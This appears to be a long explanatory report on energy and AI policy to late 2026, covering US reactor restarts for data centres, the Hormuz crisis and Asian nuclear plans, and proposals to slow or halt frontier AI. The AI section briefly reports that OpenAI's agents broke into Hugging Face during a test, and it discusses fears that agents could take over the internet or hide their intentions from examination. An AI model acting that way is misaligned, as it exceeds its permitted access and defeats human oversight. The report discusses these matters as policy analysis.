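Data centres also raise the price of the power everyone else buys, including households. In PJM, the grid that covers Pennsylvania and all or part of 12 other states, the price paid to power stations for being available rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed well over half of the 2025–26 cost to data centres. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, says that Google's contract means residential customers in Iowa pay none of the cost of Duane Arnold. That may be true of the plant itself, but it leaves out the effect of data centres on the price of other power.

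A restart eases that problem by adding supply, which a contract with a reactor that is already running does not do. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois for 20 years from 2027, when the state's payments to the plant for avoiding emissions end. The deal keeps 1,100 megawatts on the grid if Clinton would otherwise have closed, but if not, Meta has only claimed clean power that other customers were using.

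Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects to the plants on safety grounds. Engineers designed most American reactors for the weather of the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2020 a storm stronger than its cooling towers could withstand put Duane Arnold out of action. Lyman thinks owners could make the closed reactors safe but are not spending enough to do so. Higher electricity prices have not resolved that concern, though the NRC is inspecting each plant before it runs.

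The restarts compare well with new reactors on delivery time. Holtec began seeking its licence changes in late 2023, so Palisades will have taken a little over three years if it starts on time. Duane Arnold should take about as long from its announcement. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, calls this relatively quick for so much power. But hardly any other closed American reactor is still intact enough to be restarted. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, would rather owners had kept the reactors open.

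## 2026: the Hormuz crisis and nuclear power in Asia

While American owners were repairing closed reactors to supply data centres, a war cut off much of the oil and gas that Asia buys from the Persian Gulf. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency put the loss so far at 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas. The agency expects the crisis to strengthen the return of nuclear power. But several of Asia's main nuclear decisions came before the war, and any reactor ordered because of the war will probably open in the second half of the 2030s.

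### Shipping through the strait

Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. So did a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which responded by attacking merchant ships and warning others to stay away. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero. Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and later peaked at $126.

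Shipping barely recovered at first after a ceasefire on 8 April. RTÉ's *Hormuz at near standstill despite ceasefire* reported the next day that seven ships had passed in 24 hours, compared with about 140 normally. The United States began its own blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. President Trump signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, by which time the closure had run down oil stocks around the world, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*. JPT's *US-Iran Conflict Flares Back Up, Disrupts Strait of Hormuz Once Again* (2026) reports that he called the ceasefire "over" three weeks later, after new attacks on ships. On 24 August only two tankers got through, according to gCaptain's *Commodity Vessel Transits Through Strait of Hormuz Hit Three-Month Low, Data Shows* (2026).

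Oil exports recovered in the autumn, but the danger remained. By mid-October about 14 million barrels a day were going through the strait, 82% of the pre-war amount, and pipelines carried more oil around it. gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reported traffic of more than 26 tankers a day in the first 19 days of November, while shipping and insurance costs were close to their wartime highs.

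The 2.8 billion barrels lost equal nearly four weeks of the whole world's oil use.

### Why Asia, and what a reactor can replace

Asian buyers took more than 80% of both the crude oil and the LNG that passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2024. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that over 4 billion people live in countries that get more than 30% of their oil that way. LNG is harder to store than oil because it slowly boils off in its tanks. Japan had more than 200 days' worth of oil in storage before the war, while Taiwan requires its gas importers to hold only about 11 days' supply.

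A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, so it is good insurance against a blockade. But it makes electricity, so it mainly replaces the gas and coal that power stations burn. The largest reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, each have a capacity of 1,356 megawatts. At 90% of capacity, one produces about 10.7 terawatt-hours a year and saves about 2 billion cubic metres of gas, a little over 2% of what Japan uses. Even if power stations had burned all of the 60 billion cubic metres of gas lost from the Gulf, replacing it would have taken about 40 such reactors running throughout the crisis.

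Reactors can replace much less oil, because Asia uses it mostly in cars, lorries, ships, aircraft and chemical plants. The same reactor could charge about 4 million electric cars, each driven 15,000 kilometres a year, but Japan has far fewer.

The crisis therefore gave some Asian countries more reason to want reactors than others. Japan bought over 90% of its oil from the Middle East but less than a tenth of its LNG, so most of the fuel it lost was oil, which reactors cannot replace. It still had to pay more for gas, because customers of Qatar, the Gulf's main gas exporter, were bidding for cargoes from elsewhere. Taiwan, by contrast, makes nearly half its electricity from gas and bought roughly 30% of that gas from Qatar. It had closed its last reactor nine months before the war.

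### What Asian governments had already decided

| | Policy before the war | Output before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | New reactors and longer lives allowed, target of 20% of electricity by 2040 | 15 reactors restarted since Fukushima |
| Taiwan | Law changed to allow 20-year extensions, referendum on a restart failed | None after 17 May 2025 |
| South Korea | Phase-out dropped, two more large reactors confirmed | Nearly a third of electricity |
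| Philippines | Target of 1,200 megawatts by 2032, nuclear safety law passed | None, ever |

#### Japan

Japan began its return to nuclear power during the previous energy crisis. On 24 August 2022, two days before European gas prices peaked, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked officials to consider building new reactors and running old ones for longer. He also wanted to restart seven more existing reactors that had already passed the safety review introduced after Fukushima. In 2023 parliament allowed reactors to run past the 60-year limit to make up for time they had spent shut down. In 2025 the government dropped its promise to rely on nuclear power as little as possible.

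Five of Kishida's seven reactors had restarted by February 2026. The first, Takahama 1, took 11 months. The fifth, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, took three and a half years, although the regulator had approved its safety in 2017. Its owner, TEPCO, also owns the wrecked plant at Fukushima. In 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa over security lapses, and lifted the ban only in December 2023. The company then had to wait for the consent of the local governor, who gave it in November 2025.

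TEPCO started the reactor on 21 January 2026, stopped it the next day after an alarm in the control-rod system, and started it again on 9 February. The second start came 19 days before the war, so the Hormuz crisis cannot have caused the restart. Japanese reactors still faced objections when the crisis began. In a 2025 survey by the prefecture, about 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met. In January 2026 another company, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant, and the regulator halted its review of the plant.

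#### Taiwan

Taiwan's governing party had promised to end nuclear power by 2025, and the last reactor, Maanshan 2, closed on 17 May of that year. Four days earlier the opposition, which controlled the legislature, had changed the law so that reactors could run for 60 years instead of 40. In August 74% of voters in a referendum supported restarting Maanshan, but the 4.3 million votes in favour fell short of the 5 million the law required. The state power company, Taipower, still studied a restart and planned to submit a proposal in March 2026. Opponents point to an earthquake fault close to the plant and the lack of a permanent site for its waste.

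#### South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol ended South Korea's nuclear phase-out after he took office in May 2022, but he had campaigned on doing so before Russia invaded Ukraine. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, was more doubtful about new reactors. In September 2025 Lee said that one would take at least 15 years and that the country needed solar and wind power sooner. In January 2026, a month before the war, his government still confirmed plans for two large reactors to be completed in the late 2030s. South Korea could gain capacity sooner by extending the life of an existing reactor. In November 2025 the regulator allowed Kori 2, a 650-megawatt reactor that had stopped when its licence expired in 2023, to run until 2033.

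#### The Philippines

The Bataan plant dates from the era of the first oil shock, but President Ferdinand Marcos announced it in July 1973, three months before the Arab embargo. Westinghouse finished the 621-megawatt reactor in the mid-1980s for more than $2 billion. In 1986 Marcos fell from power amid accusations of bribery over the contract, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded. The new government put the plant into storage that year without loading fuel. Taxpayers kept repaying the debt until 2007.

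South Korea's state nuclear company agreed in 2024 to study whether the plant could be made to work. The National's *Asia races to expand nuclear power as Iran war exposes energy vulnerabilities* (2026) still described a revival as a possibility in November 2026. The plant would supply about 4% of Philippine electricity, mostly replacing coal, which supplies over 60%. It would do almost nothing for the country's buses and fishing boats. Critics' main objection, that the plant stands near a dormant volcano, is as strong as it was in 1986.

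### What filled the gap

World oil output from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), which summarises the agency's November oil report. Consumption was down by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third, which covered a little over half of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from stocks and the surplus that producers had been putting into storage before the war.

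"Lower use" covers drivers who switched to electric cars as well as households that could no longer get cooking gas. The agency attributed part of the fall to lost exports of refined fuel and bottled gas from the Gulf, so some people went without. It also warned that consumers were bearing more of the burden as stocks ran down.

Coal is the obvious quick substitute for gas in power stations. A company with an idle coal plant and fuel in stock can raise output within days, without a new permit or grid connection. Annual statistics will show how much extra coal Asia burned in 2026.

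Solar power takes longer than that to install but far less time than a reactor. The agency reports rapid growth in Asian and African imports of solar panels and batteries in 2026. The panels still have to be installed, but a household or factory can do that in weeks. Pakistan, which the 2022 gas crisis priced out of much of the LNG market, had already imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 alone.

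Only reactors that were already running helped in the first months. The American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility* notes that Japan's earlier restarts contributed to a world record for nuclear output in 2025. Each of those reactors reduced the gas that Japan had to buy in 2026, so the response to the 2022 shock provided some protection in the next one.

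### The agency's new projections

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, contains three main scenarios, which Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief. Current Policies counts only policies already in force, Stated Policies adds firmly developed plans, and Net Zero works backwards from a limit on global warming. None of them is a forecast. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) gives these figures for nuclear capacity, which was 420 gigawatts in 2024.

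| Scenario (gigawatts) | 2035 | 2050 | 2050 in the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 583 | 825 | 728 |
| Stated Policies | 592 | 886 | 784 |
| Net Zero | 734 | 1,203 | 1,079 |

The article gives 728 gigawatts as the previous edition's figure for both Current Policies and Stated Policies. The Stated Policies figure is probably a mistake, because World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA* gave 784 a year earlier. If so, the increase in that scenario is 102 gigawatts, or 13%, not 158.

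Most of the increase comes after 2035. Under Current Policies, the agency raised its figures by 20 gigawatts for 2035 and 97 for 2050. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* projects that reactors now under construction will add 54 gigawatts by 2030 and another 28 by 2035. Together, these additions equal about half of the net growth under Current Policies between 2024 and 2035. Even the Stated Policies figure for 2050 is well below the 1,240 gigawatts that the agency says the pledge to triple capacity would require.

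The revision is also weak evidence that the Hormuz crisis caused a revival. The agency says much of the increase is in China and the United States. The United States has plenty of its own gas, and its nuclear plans are driven more by data centres and federal targets. China was already expanding its nuclear fleet quickly before the war. Evans adds that the main scenarios overall changed little from the previous year.

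The agency examined the crisis more directly in two extra cases. The first includes measures that governments are considering but have not yet formally proposed, and in it oil and gas could decline more steeply. In the second, the agency considered whether the world could manage with no shipping through the strait.

### The comparison with the 1970s

The agency calls the effect on nuclear power "an echo of the 1970s", and the two periods are alike in some respects. War in the Middle East again made importers want fuel that nobody could blockade, and some governments already had plans ready, as French engineers had in 1973. Nearly 90 gigawatts of reactors were under construction in mid-2026, the most in over 35 years.

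The largest difference is what the reactors replace. In 1973 oil produced about a quarter of the world's electricity and roughly three quarters of Japan's, so each new reactor directly reduced oil imports. Today oil produces about 3% of the world's electricity, so a government that wants to use reactors to ease an oil shortage also has to electrify its transport. Since February, twenty-five countries have announced policies to speed up electrification, but solar and wind power can charge cars too, and neither was a serious competitor to nuclear power in the 1970s.

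Reactors also take about twice as long to build as most of France's did in the 1970s, and fewer countries are building them. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts 11 construction starts in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. Worldwide, three reactors joined the grid that year and seven closed permanently.

"Comeback" is an odd word for the 1970s, because nuclear power was already booming when the embargo began. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors in the years that followed. Anyone who expects Asia to repeat the French experience needs a reason to think it would not repeat the American one.

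### Too early to judge

Nobody knows how long the need will last. The agency expects oil supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of 2026 and by more in 2027, but that forecast depends on ships getting through a strait where attacks were increasing in November. Gulf producers are planning pipelines to carry about 7 million barrels a day around it. If they build them, the next closure will do less damage, and the case for replacing Gulf oil will be weaker. Fatih Birol, who heads the agency, sees no credible way back to the pre-crisis energy system. He may be right that buyers won't trust the Gulf as they did before, even if prices fall.

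It is also unclear how many of the nuclear promises will lead to orders. Many countries have confirmed or strengthened their plans since February, according to the agency, and more than 50 now have plans or targets. But in the World Nuclear Association's *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals*, China, France, India, Russia and the United States account for about two thirds of the capacity projected for 2050, and countries new to nuclear power account for about a tenth.

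Taiwan may provide the best evidence, because it had abandoned nuclear power completely and then lost gas supplies that its reactors could have replaced. Before the war, Taipower expected safety inspections at Maanshan to take 18 months to two years. On that schedule, the government would have to decide on a restart in late 2027 or 2028. Gas may be cheap again by then, and the earthquake risk from the fault near the plant will remain.

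## 2023 to 2026: the AI slowdown and the terms on which it would end

As of December 2026, frontier AI has barely slowed down. The slowdown consists mostly of voluntary measures at one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and can end the measures whenever it likes. Some researchers and executives want stronger limits, up to an international halt that might last decades. Whether a sudden need could undo those limits would depend largely on who has the authority to lift them and what evidence they would require.

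### From the 2023 letter to the White House accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that models were then too weak to deceive people much or to act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers during a pause.

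In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies and Amodei signed a letter warning that society "may need the option to buy time" (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). They wanted government support for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*), which is a more modest request than a slowdown itself.

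The same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. In September Amodei called for slower progress because of this break-in and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said this did not mean halting training.

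Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just discussed with his staff a voluntary pause that would depend on rivals joining in, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate legally, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Agreement on anything stricter looks difficult. Altman presented three pacing proposals to his staff, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find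 it hard to get every developer to agree.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps limits how fast a company may train models.

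### Anthropic's measures

On 30 November, Amodei announced the first measures that caused a delay. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

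Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited its own use of one model pending more tests. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from that research to safety and security.

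Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Customers keep every model they already had, including two released on 9 November.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay is real. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company may be able to answer that.

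### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the delays using a model of AI progress in which AI gradually takes over AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these medians for a waiting period.

| Wait before a new model may help with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
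|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait thus delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by up to twice that. These estimates are highly uncertain, because each is the middle of a wide range of simulated outcomes. They also rest on generous assumptions. The 14-day estimate applies only if Anthropic keeps the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

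Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, so the postponed run starts with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a delay can shrink Anthropic's lead without much effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

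Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's median, the 14-day wait would provide at most four weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, with no progress during the waits, and got 84 days.

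A slowdown this small may end without a shock. Anthropic can start pretraining as soon as it decides that it is ready, whereas reopening a German reactor would require parliament to change a law. The company plans to start in January unless it finds a reason to wait. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models, and that Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the announcement. A rival's successful new model or pressure from impatient shareholders might be enough to end the slowdown.

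### Waits and caps set by law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a federal law that would make the waiting period compulsory, initially at 60 to 90 days, and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Each wait would expire automatically, without anyone having to show that the model was safe. The wait would restrict only research on more capable models, so a hospital or an army could use the new model in the meantime.

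He would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. The company would have to improve its safety and security before the block was lifted. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a similar scheme for developers themselves. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer and other developers would pause related work and resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. Lifland expects disputes over when to block a model because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would rather the government decide than the companies.

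He sees more promise in a cap on the computing power that a company may use for AI research and development. Regulators could enforce a cap without judging whether a particular model is dangerous. But unlike a 60-day wait, a cap does not expire by itself, so somebody has to decide when to raise it. A government under pressure can also easily weaken it by raising the limit a little at a time while still saying that the cap is in force.

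Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If states did go further, Congress could not end the slowdown by repealing its own law.

### A draft agreement to halt

The most detailed terms for ending the slowdown are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China.

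The limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. Countries would ban any new run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and could use only listed methods, while smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier.

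Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored group would need about two years to reach the limit, even at full speed without a break:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

More efficient training methods would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would take 81 times as much computing to train today. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training.

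The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that evidence of this could include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but none of the conditions has a clear threshold for being met.

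An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would make the decision. It would act only by consensus, so if the two disagreed, the limits would stay. The head of the technical body could change the limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. An American president who wanted to lift the halt in an emergency would have to get China's consent or withdraw from the agreement.

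The draft's exemptions make leaving less tempting. People could keep using existing models, and it encourages AI for specific tasks such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and driving.

Arms-control treaties usually allow withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the models for the draft, lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Leaving the AI agreement could hurt a country much more, because members would deny AI chips to non-members. If a non-member seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Such threats would probably deter a small country but not the United States or China.

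The halt could also end if one power suspected the other of running a secret project. The Council would have to agree to any surprise inspection, so either power could block one on its own territory, though each could still watch the other with spies and satellites. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

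An alternative is to set a fixed period at the start, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. This would postpone the argument about evidence, but someone would still have to settle it.

### Plans A and B

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slower advance instead of a complete halt. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies in several countries publish all their AI research and advance slowly and together, so the slowdown has no single end date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers". The economy in the scenario still doubles roughly every year, so fewer people would have a reason to want the deal undone.

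Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, before any deal, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Successful talks would lead to Plan A or to a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, Lifland would turn to Plan B, in which the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

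Under Plan B, fear of a rival would therefore create the new need that ended the pause, before anyone had shown that AI was safe.

| Measure or proposal | Who could end it | Evidence needed | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Its own judgement | January 2027, unless it extends the delay |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Congress | None | Automatic for each model |
| Cap on research computing | Whoever the law puts in charge | Whatever the law requires | None built in |
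| Halt proposed by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Years of success in alignment, broad agreement that it works | None fixed |
| Plan A | The governments in the deal | High confidence in safety | Gradual, with superintelligence in 2040 |
| Pause followed by Plan B | The United States | Failed talks with China | When talks fail |

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

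Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause might be very hard to end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold advanced AI back for more than ten years.

Barnett's main reason is that companies might have to prove safety before resuming, which he doubted they could do within decades. Many people fear that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, and he knew of no method that could prove it was not doing so. People who fear for their jobs might also defend the pause. And the longer the pause lasted, the more unused chips and ideas would accumulate, which could make a government more nervous about lifting it.

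Barnett's precedents include Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the treaty of 1963. But the test moratorium was voluntary, and it ended within three years because of rivalry, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed. The treaty, which exempted underground tests, has lasted. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was short because scientists only had to show that they could manage the risk, not that there was none.

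The opposite worry is that money and rivalry would end a pause too early, and Barnett himself provides much of the argument for it. Countries have failed to abolish tax havens because any one country gains by defecting, and a country that developed advanced AI alone could gain far more. He thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state, because training keeps getting cheaper. He estimated that about 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty, could eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a human.

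Companies also have plenty to lose. In the week that Altman discussed a pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. *AI 2040* does not expect the leading company to slow down on its own to reduce the danger. Anthropic's six weeks are a small counterexample.

These two predictions are compatible because they apply to different kinds of pause. A company can drop a voluntary measure overnight, but a law that requires proof of safety could remain in force after the fears behind it had faded, while other countries went ahead. The draft treaty requires a track record and a consensus, which is less than proof. But either of the two powers could refuse to accept the evidence, for honest or strategic reasons, so Barnett's concern still applies.

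Part of his case is weaker now than it was in 2023. He thought then that the behaviour of real systems gave little support to the arguments for an AI catastrophe, and he cited GPT-4's good behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of evidence he thought was missing, although nobody was hurt.

### Amodei's case against a pause, and the replies

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, particularly in medicine, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

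Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei's figures support Lifland to some extent. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but he wants a year or two of extra time. He would make up the difference partly by restricting China's access to chips and partly through an agreement with China, though he says little about the agreement in his November essay.

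Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risk very small. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster by competing at the frontier, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate.

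Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 will not save anyone. Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when someone else does.

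That leaves out the possibility that a dramatic exit would persuade governments to slow everyone down, which is what supporters of a unilateral stop hope for. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would then be 95%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If *r* is the probability that the exit has this effect, stopping is the better choice when

0.95*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*) > 0.80

which requires *r* to be above 57%. Few people would be that confident. But if Anthropic's own chance of success is 65% rather than 80%, *r* only has to exceed 14%. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much safer AI would be in Anthropic's hands than in a rival's.

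## Needs that could undo an AI slowdown

No emergency has yet led anyone to lift a limit on frontier AI, and few limits exist, so predictions about future emergencies are partly conjecture. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, lists three common objections to a pause: companies and countries cannot coordinate one, the world cannot afford to lose the benefits, and AI is too weak to need one. A new need would strengthen the objection about lost benefits. How much it did so would depend on five questions:

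1. Could the need arise suddenly?
2. Would meeting it take a more capable model, or would existing ones do?
3. How long would the delivery time be?
4. Who could lift the restriction?
5. Would an exemption be enough?

A sudden need creates an opportunity to change policy. But resuming frontier development is unnecessary if existing models can meet the need, and it would not help if a new model would arrive too late. These two conditions matter most for binding limits, because Anthropic can drop its voluntary measures without an emergency.

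### A pandemic

Suppose that governments halt frontier AI development in late 2027 but let people keep using existing models. On 1 March 2028 scientists publish the genome of a new virus, about as contagious and deadly as the one that caused COVID-19. If vaccine developers match the fastest times of 2020, regulators authorise the first vaccine at the end of January 2029.

| Stage | Hypothetical dates | Days | What a more capable model might save (conjecture) |
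|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 to 4 March 2028 | 3 | Up to 3 days |
| First doses, laboratory and animal tests | 4 March to 6 May | 63 | Perhaps a few weeks |
| Small trials, preparation of the large one | 6 May to 16 September | 133 | Perhaps weeks, through a better choice of dose |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 16 September to 30 December | 105 | Little, because volunteers have to fall ill |
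| Remaining safety data and authorisation | 30 December to 31 January 2029 | 32 | Perhaps a week or two |

Designing the vaccine instantly would shorten the programme by less than 1%. If a better model also halved the time for the first doses and early tests, the programme would be about five weeks, or 10%, shorter in total. That could matter a great deal, since Watson and colleagues estimate from official death counts that COVID-19 vaccines averted an average of almost 40,000 deaths a day in their first year.

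But a new model would probably come too late to save those weeks. If governments lifted the halt on 1 April and a developer then took six months to train, test and release a better model, the model would be ready on 1 October, two weeks after the large trial began.

Testing may already hold science back more than a shortage of ideas does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

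Blekhman gives the example of Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. Most of the others make the molecules quickly, check their quality and test them in cells and mice, so Capable's speed comes largely from its fast laboratory.

A more capable model might shorten the testing too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that AI could soon predict whether a drug is toxic, choose better doses and replace some patients in a control group. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can make the next experiment more informative even where physical experiments limit the speed of research. Regulators would have to accept such methods, and they would have little data on a new virus to check the methods against. The methods would be more useful if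 regulators had approved them before the outbreak.

If a pandemic struck during an AI slowdown, an exemption from the restrictions would probably be enough. The draft treaty to halt AI already allows models for drug discovery, and existing general models could keep helping with everything else. Politicians might still lift more of the restrictions than developing a vaccine required. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on poor evidence, and a president who believed a bigger model would end a pandemic might act just as hastily.

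### Disease and ageing

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He writes that he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants AI to advance more slowly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed argument that delay costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He starts with a choice between building it now and never building it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that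 superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

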